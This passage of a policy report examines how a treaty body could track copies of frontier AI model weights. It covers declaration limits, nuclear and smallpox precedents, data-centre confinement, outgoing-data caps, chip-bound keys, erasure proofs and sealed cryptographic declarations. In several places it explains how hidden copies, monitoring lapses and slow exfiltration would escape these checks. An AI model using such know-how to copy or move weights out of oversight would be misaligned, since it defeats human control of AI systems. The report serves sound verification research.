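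In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that states would raise a limit on training compute in steps as certain conditions were met. Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the states could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

If the limit rose from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in the fifth year, the example run, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would no longer need an exemption. Its developer could fairly complain about having to count copies while a competitor trains an identical model and declares nothing. The declarations would also achieve less, since a thief could find similar models elsewhere.

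Some older models may still be dangerous after the limit rises. Finke's conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society, and states might meet them through better defences that depend partly on knowing where dangerous models are. The authority might also have granted the exemption because the model was unusually dangerous and someone needed to study it, in which case the model could be worrying at any size.

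A reasonable compromise is to end the duty once the new limit would allow the run without an exemption and the latest tests show no ability that requires special storage. The developer would file one last declaration, and the Treaty body would keep it with the model's hashes in case a stolen copy turned up later. If states lowered the limit again, they would at least know where the copies had last been.

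Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand. A developer that kept a full checkpoint could resume training on the day the limit ends. The custody declarations would show the Treaty body which developers were keeping full checkpoints, although some would have good reasons to keep them.

If a state leaves early, the notice period also affects how many declarations it must make before it goes. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, which leaves time for at least four declarations at 90-day intervals. Finke suggests four months, which guarantees only one. The Treaty body should be able to demand an extra declaration as soon as a state gives notice.

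Some developers may never delete their weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the models' research value and the possibility that they have interests of their own. A custody duty that ends only with deletion would then last as long as the company. Because someone may buy a bankrupt developer's weights, the duty should outlast the company and pass to whoever holds the file.

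Keeping a promise like Anthropic's need not be much of a burden, because it requires no running copies and two or three offline copies would be enough to guard against accidents. The Treaty body could put such a model in an archived class once the developer had stopped running it and deleted the other copies. The holder would then have to make a declaration once a year and give notice before putting the model back into use.

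## Whether a declared number of copies can be checked

Suppose inspectors visit all six places where the developer of the example run says it keeps the final weights. They find the seven declared copies, and every hash matches the final report. They now know that at least seven copies exist. They don't know whether there is an eighth, and no further work on those seven copies will tell them. The reasoning is short:

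1. Copying a file leaves the original exactly as it was.
2. The seven declared copies therefore look the same whether or not someone has made an eighth.
3. An inspection that would give the same result in both cases is no evidence for either.
4. So inspecting the declared copies can't confirm that there are only seven.

The first step still holds even though computers often record when a program last opened a file. The developer runs the computers and can alter those records, so an inspector who relies on them has to trust the developer.

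The third step holds for deliberate concealment. An inspector who arrives thinking there is a 20% chance of a hidden copy should still think so after finding all seven declared copies, because anyone hiding a copy would keep the others in order. If the inspector is instead worried that the developer has forgotten a copy, tidy records are mildly reassuring.

Inspectors can't prove that the declared number of copies is correct, but they can show that it is wrong if they find fewer copies than declared or an undeclared one on a declared server.

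Inspectors also cannot realistically search everywhere else for copies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) classifies the enforcement measures in eight proposed AI agreements. These include chip registers, cameras, factory inspections and satellite surveillance, but none involves counting copies of weights. According to the paper, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. An eighth copy of the example model needs only two chips to run and none while in storage. The paper also cites work by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located the buildings for only 15% of the total.

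### Why the same check works for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors face a similar task and have a good method for it. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the equation they apply to a defined area over a defined period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

The first three terms give the stock expected from the records, and the last is the stock inspectors find. The table compares two invented examples, a plutonium store with sealed containers and a register of copies.

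| | Plutonium, nothing stolen | Plutonium, 5 kg stolen | Weights, no secret copy | Weights, one secret copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120 kg | 120 kg | 6 | 6 |
| Recorded receipts, or copies made | 30 kg | 30 kg | 2 | 2 |
| Recorded removals, or deletions | 25 kg | 25 kg | 1 | 1 |
| Closing stock found | 125 kg | 120 kg | 7 | 7 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 5 kg | 0 | 0 |

The equation reveals the plutonium theft because stolen plutonium is missing from the store, whereas secretly copying the weights leaves the declared copies in place. The last column shows two copies made and seven in existence, but the true figures are three and eight. Both figures in the column are too low by one, so the errors cancel and the balance is still zero.

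Comparing books with stock fails for copies of weights because the number of copies can rise even if the holder receives none. The cause isn't measurement error. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, expects a plant that processes material in bulk to show some difference between its books and its stock, because measurements are imprecise and some material stays in the equipment. For countable items the difference should be zero, and copies of weights are countable items that inspectors can identify perfectly by hash.

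Nuclear accounting similarly cannot detect plutonium made in a secret reactor, because that plutonium is never recorded. But inspectors can look for the reactor, fuel and reprocessing plant needed to make it. Copying the example model without declaring it gives inspectors much less to look for, because it takes only a portable drive and about twenty minutes.

Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that nuclear inspectors supplement accounting with containment, such as seals on containers, and surveillance, such as cameras. These methods do carry over to weights, because they check that nothing has left and don't depend on something being missing afterwards.

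### Confining the weights to one data centre

If the weights never leave the data centre where the developer trained them, the number of copies inside matters much less, since the same walls and guards protect them all. Inspectors then have to establish that no copy has left.

Scher and Thiergart propose this kind of quarantine, at the original data centre or a few others, as a way to know where a model is running. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to five years to develop. They think it is straightforward except that it needs very good security, which someone would probably have to monitor continuously.

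The exception is large because the security has to withstand insiders. Companies ordinarily guard against bribed or angry employees, but under a treaty the insider may be the company itself or the host country's government, either of which would control the guards, doors and network. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries would have to collaborate on security, which in practice probably means foreign inspectors checking people and equipment on the way out. Broken disks could not go back to the manufacturer, so someone would have to destroy them on site.

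The example developer would have to change its arrangements completely. If it trained the model at site A, six of its seven stored copies are already elsewhere. The outside evaluators would have to test the model inside the building. One fire could destroy every copy unless the Treaty body allowed a second confined site and escorted the weights there.

Confinement must begin before the run saves its first checkpoint. Inspectors who arrive after training has ended can guard the building from then on, but they can't know whether copies left it earlier. A later lapse in monitoring creates the same problem. If a camera in a plutonium store fails for an hour, inspectors can restore their confidence by measuring the stock again. After an hour's lapse at the data centre, they would find every file in place even if someone had copied the weights.

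Despite these demands, confinement has an advantage over any count of copies. If it has worked without a break since training began, there are no copies outside the building, and a state could accept the deletion of everything inside as the end of the model.

### Limiting how much data can leave

Inspectors can help confine the weights by restricting the data connection. The table shows how long it would take to transfer the example model out at different connection speeds, at full precision and as a 4-bit copy.

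| Speed of the outgoing line | 140 GB | 44 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 31 hours | 10 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 13 days | 4 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 130 days | 41 days |

A slow connection helps against thieves, but much less against a developer that wants to move the weights out, because the developer can wait 13 days for the transfer to finish. To rule out a hidden transfer by limiting volume alone, the Treaty body would have to cap the total data that ever leaves at less than the size of the smallest useful copy.

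Whether a cap on outgoing data is practical depends on the number of users. If each of the example developer's 250 average running copies writes 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the developer sends customers 86 GB a day, nearly enough to hold two 4-bit copies of the model. Any cap that allowed this traffic would also allow the weights out. A safety institute that keeps the model for research could still send out 24 MB a day, or about six million tokens, under a cap of 44 GB over five years. Its staff could run large automated tests inside the building and take out only the results. The Treaty body would need to set the real cap somewhat lower, since better compression may shrink the model further.

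For a commercial service, inspectors would have to check the contents of the outgoing data. They could rerun a random sample of customers' requests on the declared weights and compare the results with the answers the service sent, since weights disguised as answers would not match. The service would need to record any randomness used to generate each answer, and the reruns would need to take place somewhere both sides trust.

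The equipment for slow connections seems to be nearly available. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of chips (128, for example) with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's answers but would be too slow for the group to join a larger training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and would require physical access to the chips but no access to the code. They proposed it to prevent secret training, but the slow link would also delay the removal of weights. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 proposal to keep weights in a data centre by limiting uploads. Anthropic's limit on outgoing data, mentioned earlier, shows that at least one large developer considers the idea compatible with serving customers.

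A data limit covers only the cables that inspectors know about. It has no effect on someone who walks out with a drive, so it can't replace searches at the door.

### Counting keys instead of copies

Encryption alone doesn't help with counting copies. An ordinary key is a tiny file, so the argument about the eighth copy of the weights also applies to a second copy of the key.

Encryption could restrict where a model runs if the key is inside a chip built never to release it. Each approved chip would have its own secret key. The developer would encrypt the weights and prepare, for each approved chip, a locked version of the decryption key that only that chip could open. Someone who copied the encrypted file could not run the model without an approved chip. Scher and Thiergart mention this as one way to know where the copies of a model are.

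Inspectors would then count chips, which, like plutonium, are conserved. The developer's 400 running copies use 800 H100s. If two chips go missing, they leave two empty slots, and the balance equation works again: 800 + 0 − 0 − 798 = 2. The Treaty body could use the MIRI draft's chip register to record which chips can unlock the model.

This depends on two conditions. The weights must never have existed in readable form outside such chips, so the developer would have to use the chips from the first step of training. The key must also stay secret in every chip. Anyone who extracts it from one chip can decrypt the weights and save them as an ordinary file, which anyone can then copy without limit, even with the other 799 chips still in their slots.

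Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips can withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and warn that chips used to decrypt weights may not be secure enough. Baker and colleagues list built-in chip security as one of six possible layers of verification. They say it could allow the most transparency into what chips are doing, but still has unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. A Chinese inspector would want proof that an American chip has no hidden way to release its key, and an American inspector would want the same proof for a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues think the necessary research includes developing a reliable way to check a finished chip against its published design, and open designs that many experts have examined. Insecure chips already in use might need replacing.

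Scher and Thiergart also offer a more speculative idea that needs a smaller amount of secure hardware. A monitored centre would keep one small part of the model, such as a single layer, and run that part of the calculation for every user. If the example model has 80 layers, the centre would hold less than 2 GB and the other 138 GB could be anywhere. Every use of the model would have to pass through the centre, so the Treaty body could measure use without finding any copies. However, the missing layer would have to be very difficult to reproduce, because someone with the other 79 layers could try to train a replacement, probably with much less compute than the original run.

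### Proving that a device is empty

When a developer reports that it has deleted a copy, inspectors may want proof. Since 2010, researchers have worked on *proofs of secure erasure*, which let a device prove that it has overwritten its memory.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces the idea to Perito and Tsudik. In their method, the inspector's computer sends the device enough fresh random data to fill its whole memory. The device must then compute a hash of all this data, using the last part it received as the key. Because the key arrives last, the device must store everything else before it can start. Random data can't be compressed, so this leaves no room for the memory's previous contents. The goal, as defined in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), is that at some moment during the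 procedure the device's entire writable memory holds the same data as the inspector's copy.

Sending that much data is slow, so later researchers looked for ways to send less. In 2011 Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs proposed a method in which the inspector sends only a short random value, and the device uses it to compute enough linked values to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for a few of these values at random, and the device must answer faster than it could recompute them. The computation grows with the square of the memory size, so the method is impractical for large memories. Karvelas and Kiayias reduced the computation in 2014, but their method guarantees erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

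All of these methods fail if the device can get help from a second device, which could store the random data and compute the answer while the first kept its old contents. Most designs therefore assume that inspectors have cut the device off from every other machine. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proves that some methods are secure even when the device can contact an outside helper, if that contact is slow enough. The inspector times a series of quick exchanges, and a device that has to consult the helper answers late.

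Gil-Pons and colleagues then compared seven methods on three small microcontrollers, which communicated with a laptop over Bluetooth. Erasing 2 to 8 kilobytes took between 1.3 and 31 seconds with the fastest software for each combination of method and microcontroller. No method was best in every case. Some of the methods work even if the device has an outside helper. With 71 timed exchanges, these gave a device that had erased less than 90% of its memory at most one chance in a thousand of passing. Raising the threshold to 99% would take hundreds of exchanges.

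The example model is about 17 million times larger than the largest memory in those tests. On a server with 30 terabytes of disk space, the missing 10% would be 3 terabytes, enough for 21 full copies of the model, and even 1% would be enough for two.

Inspectors on site could prevent outside help by unplugging the network cable, then use Perito and Tsudik's original method, which covers the whole memory. Filling 30 terabytes over a 10-gigabit connection would take just under seven hours. But modern solid-state drives have spare storage that ordinary software can't reach, and their controllers determine where new data goes. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025) reports that overwriting such a drive can leave between 4% and 75% of the data intact. Gil-Pons and colleagues also say that erasure proofs are meant to remove malicious software, not to defeat forensic recovery. Inspectors who are already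 on site would do better to shred the drives.

A remote alternative, mentioned earlier, is to destroy the key to an encrypted copy. *MemTrust* (2026), a design for storing the memories of AI systems, does this with a separate key for every stored item, because physical deletion in a cloud is nearly impossible to verify. Destroying a key takes almost no time, even for a very large file. It is good evidence only if the key was in secure hardware and no other copy existed. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* lists poor key management and data left in temporary storage among the practical weaknesses of this method.

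A proof of erasure covers only one device, however good it is. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, has a fairly thorough deletion procedure. It removes an item from each registered store, searches the stores again, and issues a sealed receipt if no search finds the item. The procedure does not cover backups or remote machines, so a receipt can be genuine even if a backup still holds a complete copy. Likewise, a developer that declared seven copies but held eight could give the Treaty body seven genuine proofs of erasure and keep the eighth copy.

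Erasure proofs are therefore most useful when combined with confinement. If inspectors know that all copies of the model are in one building, they can eliminate it by wiping or shredding every device there.

### Smallpox and the boxes in the cold room

Most developers and governments will not accept a sealed building with foreign guards, at least at first, so a custody regime would depend mainly on declarations. The history of smallpox gives some idea of how well declarations work. Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, can be copied, as a file can. A laboratory can grow more from a small sample and keep the rest, so balancing the recorded stocks cannot show that the records are complete.

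As smallpox disappeared during the 1970s, laboratories became the main remaining source of infection that anyone could control. In 1978 a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. This was the last recorded outbreak, according to *Smallpox stocks do not belong to the United States or Russia* (Hammond, 2011), a brief that argues for destroying the remaining stocks. The World Health Organization (WHO) had already been asking its member states which laboratories held the virus, and asking those laboratories to destroy their stocks or send them to an approved centre.

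By late 1978 every member state and territory except Kampuchea (now Cambodia) had replied. WHO identified 76 laboratories from the replies and its own enquiries, and 65 of them had given up their stocks by November 1978. (*Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* gives a figure of 75 laboratories in 1975.) *Smallpox* says six laboratories still had stocks in May 1980, when the World Health Assembly accepted that the disease was gone. By the end of 1983 only two were left, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Hammond notes that the available WHO records don't distinguish the states that destroyed their virus from those that transferred it.

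Smallpox inspectors concentrated on declared stocks. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of WHO's official history, describes a 1980 recommendation that every laboratory still holding the virus report to WHO each year and accept periodic inspections. The recommendation did not cover laboratories that said they had none.

On 1 July 2014, a US Food and Drug Administration scientist was clearing a cold storage room at the National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, Maryland, because his laboratory was moving. He found 12 cardboard boxes that were not his, containing 327 glass vials, six of them labelled as variola. The agency's review, FDA (2016), dates the vials to between about 1946 and 1964. The building opened in 1968, so someone must have carried the boxes in, but the review could not establish who had made the vials or how they got there. The six variola vials went to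 Atlanta, where staff destroyed them in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

The United States hosted one of the two official smallpox repositories, but for 34 years it also had an undeclared stock. Nobody seems to have lied. The FDA found that no single person was responsible for everything in the shared room, and that the agency had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980 or in 2003, when a new federal programme for dangerous agents began. International inspections of the repository in Atlanta, however frequent, would not have found the boxes in Bethesda.

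There may be other stocks of smallpox virus. *The Role of Brincidofovir in Preparation for a Potential Smallpox Outbreak* mentions a US intelligence review that concluded that four countries, including Iraq and North Korea, held the virus without declaring it. This conclusion deserves some caution because it is an intelligence judgment, not a finding by inspectors.

Even so, the declarations achieved a lot. Dozens of laboratories gave up their stocks, mostly voluntarily, and no case of smallpox has been recorded since 1978. An accident can happen only where the virus is kept, so cutting the number of places that held it from 76 to two, plus one forgotten box, removed most of the danger of accidents. It gave much less protection against a government that wanted to keep the virus secretly. Declarations for weights should likewise work better against carelessness and ordinary theft than against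 a state that sets out to hide copies.

The FDA's remedies are easy to apply to weights. The agency now assigns one person to every storage unit, requires departing scientists to hand over or destroy their material, and plans unannounced audits. It also searched places where it expected to find nothing. The example developer could also forget a tape in vault D when the storage contract ends, or the copy at laboratory F when the evaluator there changes jobs. A simple program could list every file above one gigabyte on all the developer's systems, and staff would have to explain any that were not in the register. Searching by size would also find converted copies that no longer match a declared hash.

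### Is an unverifiable declaration worth anything?

A sceptic can make a strong case against declarations that nobody can verify. Honest developers would look after their copies anyway, and inspectors could not tell if a dishonest one declared seven copies when it had eight. The paperwork would burden only honest developers, and officials might relax because the numbers in their files were consistent.

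The sceptic is right about inspections, and no other evidence can rule out a hidden copy either, but a single witness or document may be enough to prove that one exists. Suppose one of the developer's directors has signed a statement that there are seven copies in six places. An employee then gives the Treaty body an invoice for a storage vault that is not in the declaration, and the tape inside has the declared hash. The tape proves the statement false, and nobody has to prove what the developer meant to do with it. Without a declaration, the invoice would show only that the developer paid for storage, which is legal. The signed statement can be used this way even if it stayed sealed until the day of the dispute.

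The methods for finding such witnesses are also the closest to being ready. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff as highly feasible within a year. They suggest guarantees of asylum for whistleblowers and interviews in neutral places. A declaration makes the interviews more useful, because inspectors can ask twenty employees whether they have ever seen the file anywhere other than the six declared places. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three more of their six layers. They consider the effect uncertain, since for whistleblowers it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

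A hidden copy is much more likely to be revealed if many people know about it. Suppose each of them has an independent 3% chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that at least one does so within five years is 78% if ten people know, 26% if two know and 14% if only one knows. One person can copy the weights and hide them, so a declaration does little to deter anyone from keeping a spare. But a company would need engineers, chips and probably customers to earn money from the copy or train it further, so declarations are better at deterring secret use of a model than secret possession.

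Smallpox also provides an example of a witness. Ken Alibek, a Soviet official who defected to the United States, said the Soviet weapons programme had made tons of weaponised virus. If he was right, a country entrusted with one of the world's two research stocks was secretly producing the virus as a weapon. His account shows the limits of relying on witnesses. It rested largely on his word, and the Soviet Union no longer existed by the time he defected, so there was nobody to punish.

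Requiring a declaration also gives the person who signs it a reason to check what they hold. In 1980 no one at the FDA had to sign a list of what was in the agency's cold rooms. An official who faced a penalty for signing a false list might have sent someone to open the boxes, although a careless one might have signed without checking. This benefit doesn't depend on catching liars, and for most developers it is probably the larger benefit of a declaration.

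To avoid the false comfort the sceptic warns about, the Treaty body should record the example developer's figure as "at least seven copies" and plan for the possibility of another. It can use the list to decide which sites need better guards, or whom to call after a theft. It should be much more careful about giving anything in return for a deletion. Suppose a state offers to erase a dangerous model if its rivals allow it a larger training run. Unless inspectors have confined the weights since the first day of training, nobody could check that the state had erased every copy.

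## Who may read the declarations

A full custody declaration for the example run lists six places, who holds each copy and who can decrypt it. An inspector needs those details to check the copies. A thief could use them to pick the least guarded site or the employee easiest to bribe, and a saboteur would learn which buildings to attack.

The final report would interest rivals more than thieves. Suppose the example model scores 35% on a test, and a rival's model, trained with the same compute, scores 20%. A rival who read the report would learn that better methods exist, and the list of changes made during the run may hint at what they are. A high score for planning laboratory work would also show thieves which exempted model is worth stealing.

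A developer may also be less honest if it expects a competitor to read its list, because it then has a reason to leave out the copy of the weights it values most, even if it has broken no other rule.

### Everything goes to Washington and Beijing

Article X of the MIRI draft requires the Treaty body to protect commercial, industrial and state secrets. But under paragraph 4, the body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, including declarations, registers and inspection results, and it "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC".

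If states added custody declarations to the draft, this rule would cover them. The Chinese government would receive an American developer's six addresses, and the American government would receive a Chinese developer's. Both governments would also receive a French developer's list, but France would have no matching right to see American or Chinese developers' lists.

Scher and colleagues believe that both powers will insist on verification based on their own analysis, and that two separate efforts make the system more reliable. They also expect the Treaty body to depend on national intelligence, because giving it an adequate intelligence service of its own would be unprecedented. Unfiltered declarations are therefore valuable to national intelligence agencies. If an informant tells the CIA about an undeclared storage vault near Shanghai, only someone with both the tip and the Chinese declaration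 can see that the vault is missing. The CIA may not want to share the tip with an international body.

The START I treaty of 1991 is also a precedent for exchanging locations. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange the coordinates of their strategic weapons sites in a classified annex. Baker and colleagues cite the two countries' sharing of nuclear base locations when they consider whether a list of data centres could become a list of military targets. They think deterrence and physical shielding could reduce that risk. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in declaring chip clusters because declared clusters are easier to disable, by sabotage or military strikes if all else fails.

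The precedent fits chips better than weights. Knowing where a missile silo is doesn't give a rival the missile, and everyone would notice an attack on the silo. But a rival that knows where weights are stored can try to copy them, and the owner may never find out. If Wiblin is right to suspect that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, it would learn from the Article X declarations where weights are stored.

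Article X could also endanger whistleblowers. Suppose an employee of a Chinese developer tells the Treaty body about a hidden copy. Another paragraph protects the employee's identity, but the Treaty body would still have to pass on the tip. The Chinese government would then learn that someone had reported the copy, and could move it. If only ten people knew about the copy, withholding the employee's name would not protect them much.

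Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification may leak sensitive information, and advise the Treaty body to avoid collecting such information where possible. They also mention the "third party rule" common among intelligence agencies, under which an agency needs the originator's permission to pass on what it has received. If the Treaty body followed this rule, the United States could stop it from sharing an American developer's addresses with China. But China would then have to trust the Treaty body that the list was accurate, and the drafters doubt that either power would accept that.

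### Should the Treaty body hold a copy of the model?

The MIRI draft does not settle whether the Treaty body would receive the final model or only examine it on site. If the developer sends the file, there will be an eighth stored copy to guard. If the Treaty body collected models from many developers, a single break-in could expose them all. Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand attacks by well-resourced states. The Treaty body would face the same attackers, and some of its staff would come from the states that want the models.

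Read literally, Article X might even require the Treaty body to pass the weights to both governments, because the weights are information it has received. Article XIII has a more specific rule that states need the owner's consent to access a model. That rule should probably prevail, but the treaty should make this explicit.

It is reasonable to argue that the Treaty body should have a copy, so that it could repeat its tests every year without waiting for the developer, which might delay or claim to have lost the file. But Article XIII allows tests in monitored clusters as well as on the Treaty body's premises, so the testers could go to the model and use the hash in the final report to check that they had been given the right file.

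Baker and colleagues describe small computing clusters that take in large amounts of data but release only small results, and whose physical security both sides can confirm. The developer would load its 140 GB of weights, the Treaty body would load its secret test questions, and only the scores, perhaps a few kilobytes, would come out. Confidential computing could offer similar protection on ordinary chips. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of confidential computing, so it is not yet a safe way to protect weights from a rival state.

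Until something better exists, the Treaty body should test the model at the developer's site and take a copy only in unusual cases, such as when a developer is about to close and nobody else can keep the file safely.

### Confidential reading

The IAEA has a stricter rule on confidentiality. Its standard safeguards agreement requires it to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" that it learns through inspections, and its statute forbids staff to disclose them. Scher and colleagues, who cite these rules as precedents, note that leakers face criminal penalties. Neither passage they quote gives two member states a right to read everything. Despite these rules, the agency publishes regular, detailed reports on nuclear developments.

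Another approach is to let officials read sensitive material only where it is kept. The MIRI draft does this for training code and data. This would also work for the detailed compute logs in a final report, because nobody can memorise thousands of pages. It would hardly protect a custody declaration, since an official could memorise six addresses in a few minutes.

### How a sealed declaration works

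*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed a way for a state to commit to a complete list without showing it to anyone. The scheme was meant for talks between the United States and North Korea. The Americans wanted a full declaration of nuclear sites at the start, but that would have given them a target list they could keep if the talks failed. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had already explored the idea for warheads, because most states are reluctant to declare their stocks.

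The North Korean version would work like this:

1. A grid divides the map into 151,200 points, each about a mile from the next.
2. North Korea writes an entry for every point, stating either what is there or that there is nothing. It would probably have 100 to 200 sites to declare.
3. It adds a secret random number to each entry. Without this number, someone could guess an entry, hash the guess and see whether it matched. A second random number, supplied by the inspectors, proves that North Korea sealed the entry after receiving it.
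4. It hashes the entries and combines them in a Merkle tree, as a developer could do with its checkpoints. It publishes only the root, which is 32 bytes long and would fit on a slip of paper.
5. Before an inspection, it opens the entry for one site. Inspectors check the entry against the root and then visit the site. All the other entries stay sealed.

North Korea could not change an entry afterwards, because the opened entry would no longer match the published root. An entry can also have layers, so that the state first reveals the type and location of a site, and only just before the visit what is stored there.

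If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the grid point and North Korea would open the entry for that point. If the entry listed the site, inspectors could inspect it in the normal order. If the entry read "nothing", they would make a special visit.

Philippe and colleagues illustrated the design with a sample sealed entry for an invented weapons store, but reported no field trial. Only North Korea makes a commitment in their example, though they suggest that the United States and Russia could use a similar scheme for arms reductions.

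Later proposals develop parts of the idea. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that a state could seal a declaration about its missile silos, and that public random numbers could determine which silos it must show to be empty. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, add zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a state prove it was obeying a treaty's limits without revealing its warhead data. Scher, citing the 2019 design, suggests that AI developers keep a signed record of their code for later audits.

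### Opening the seven entries

An American and a Chinese developer could each seal a custody declaration, and their governments could exchange the roots. Neither government would lose anything by going first, because a root reveals nothing about the list. The Treaty body could also comply fully with Article X by passing on everything it had, which would be the two roots and any entries the developers had opened.

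Suppose the example developer's declaration has seven entries, one for each stored copy, and one entry falsely places a backup tape in vault D when the tape is in another country. If inspectors visit the places listed in *k* randomly chosen entries, their chance of finding the false entry is *k*/7. The table also gives the chance of finding at least one of two false entries, and of finding an eighth copy that the developer left off the list.

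| Entries opened | One false entry | Two false entries | Omitted eighth copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 29% | 0% |
| 2 | 29% | 52% | 0% |
| 3 | 43% | 71% | 0% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If one entry is false, the chance of detecting it equals the share of the list that inspectors see. Seeing three of the seven entries gives them a 43% chance. The entries have to be drawn at random, because a developer that chose the order would open the false one last. Philippe and colleagues recognise that North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself, starting with sites the Americans already knew about.

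Opening entries never reveals an omitted copy, because the seal only fixes what is on the list. The map version helps if the Treaty body already suspects a particular warehouse. If the developer opens the entry for that warehouse, the entry reads "nothing", and inspectors then find a tape there that matches the declared hash, the developer has made a false statement that it can't revise.

This works less well for tapes than for missiles. Philippe and colleagues suggest using satellites to watch for movements between sites, but satellites cannot detect someone wiping a tape. The MIRI draft gives a state 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site, which is more than enough time to wipe the tapes there. Inspectors should request entry only when they are at the door, and be allowed in immediately.

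The developer's own staff could also look for omissions. Baker and colleagues describe a way for employees to check a declaration that inspectors are not allowed to read. The developer puts the declaration on a computer in a room that both sides have secured. An employee reads the parts related to their work while a representative from each side supervises, out of view of the screen. The inspectors take away only a hash, which shows that the employee read the same declaration the developer had sealed. A storage engineer might notice that the declaration omitted a vault, and report it without revealing the other addresses to a rival government.

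The rules also need to cover lost random numbers, because a developer cannot open an entry without its number. The Treaty body should treat an entry that nobody can open as false. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide could claim to have lost the number.

### What to publish

If the declarations are published, outsiders can notice mistakes that officials miss or prefer to ignore. For example, a former contractor who reads that the developer has declared six storage sites may remember a seventh. Publication also helps countries outside the Executive Council, because they would otherwise depend on what the United States and China chose to tell them. Article XIII of the MIRI draft lets the Director-General share detailed information with the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, a condition that would be very hard for a routine report to meet.

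Publishing some items carries little risk. Outsiders already estimate the training compute of many models, so publishing the total would seldom help a rival much. If the hashes were public, a model-sharing site could check every upload against them and catch an exact copy of a stolen model on the day it was posted. A buyer of stolen weights could use the same hashes to confirm that the weights were genuine, but the buyer could also learn a good deal by running the model.

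The case for secrecy is much stronger for addresses and the names of key holders, which would help a thief far more than the public. Detailed test results fall in between, because independent researchers could find errors in them, but the results may also contain dangerous technical information or show rivals which methods worked.

No draft agreement divides the items by reader. The table proposes one way to do it:

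| Item | Who could read it |
|---|---|
| Permit, purpose, dates and total compute | Everyone |
| Hashes of the weights, and the root for the checkpoints | Everyone |
| Number of stored copies and of sites | Everyone |
| Whether any test result triggers stricter storage | Everyone |
| Full test results and how the testers obtained them | Treaty body |
| Compute logs and changes to the code or method | Treaty body, at the developer's site |
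| Site and holder of each copy | Sealed until a random draw or a challenge |
| Key holders | Sealed until inspectors check that copy |

Without an exception to Article X, the Treaty body would have to send the items it received to both governments. The developer's own government would read everything, because it would have to send the police if there were a theft and judge which sites needed better guards. The Treaty body could not judge this from a sealed list. If the developer suspected a theft, it would immediately open all the entries to the Treaty body.

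The addresses don't have to stay secret forever, because an old address is of little use to a thief once the developer has deleted the copy and left the site. Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state sign each new commitment together with a hash of the previous one, so that it can't rewrite its history. A developer could do the same and open its old entries after, say, five years. Investigators could then compare them with invoices and staff records, and a developer that had lied about vault D would still face a penalty.

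## Fine-tunes and other models derived from the declared weights

A custody declaration can list every copy of the example model and still omit a *derivative model*, which is a model made by changing the weights. Anyone who has the weights can make one in an afternoon. The seven stored copies would stay where they were, and the new file's hash would match nothing in the final report. The rules therefore need to state which derivatives a holder must report, and inspectors need ways to recognise unreported ones.

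### How much of the original each kind keeps

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. It changes most of the weights slightly and keeps the model's structure. An *adapter*, a small set of added weights, does not work without the original weights. *Merging* combines the weights of several models, usually by averaging corresponding weights, and works best when the models come from the same base model.

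Compression makes a model smaller, either by quantization or by *pruning*, which removes the weights or layers that contribute least. Developers usually train a model further after pruning to recover lost performance. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an older one, the teacher. The student shares no weights with the teacher.

The table gives invented cases for the example model.

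| Derivative | What it keeps of the original weights | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on 50 million tokens | All, slightly changed | 2.1 × 10^19 |
| Adapter trained on the same data | All, unchanged | About 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Average of two fine-tunes | A blend of both | None |
| 4-bit copy | All, rounded | None |
| Pruned to half size, then trained on 10 billion tokens | About half | 2.1 × 10^21 |
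| Student with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of the model's output | None | 4.8 × 10^21 |

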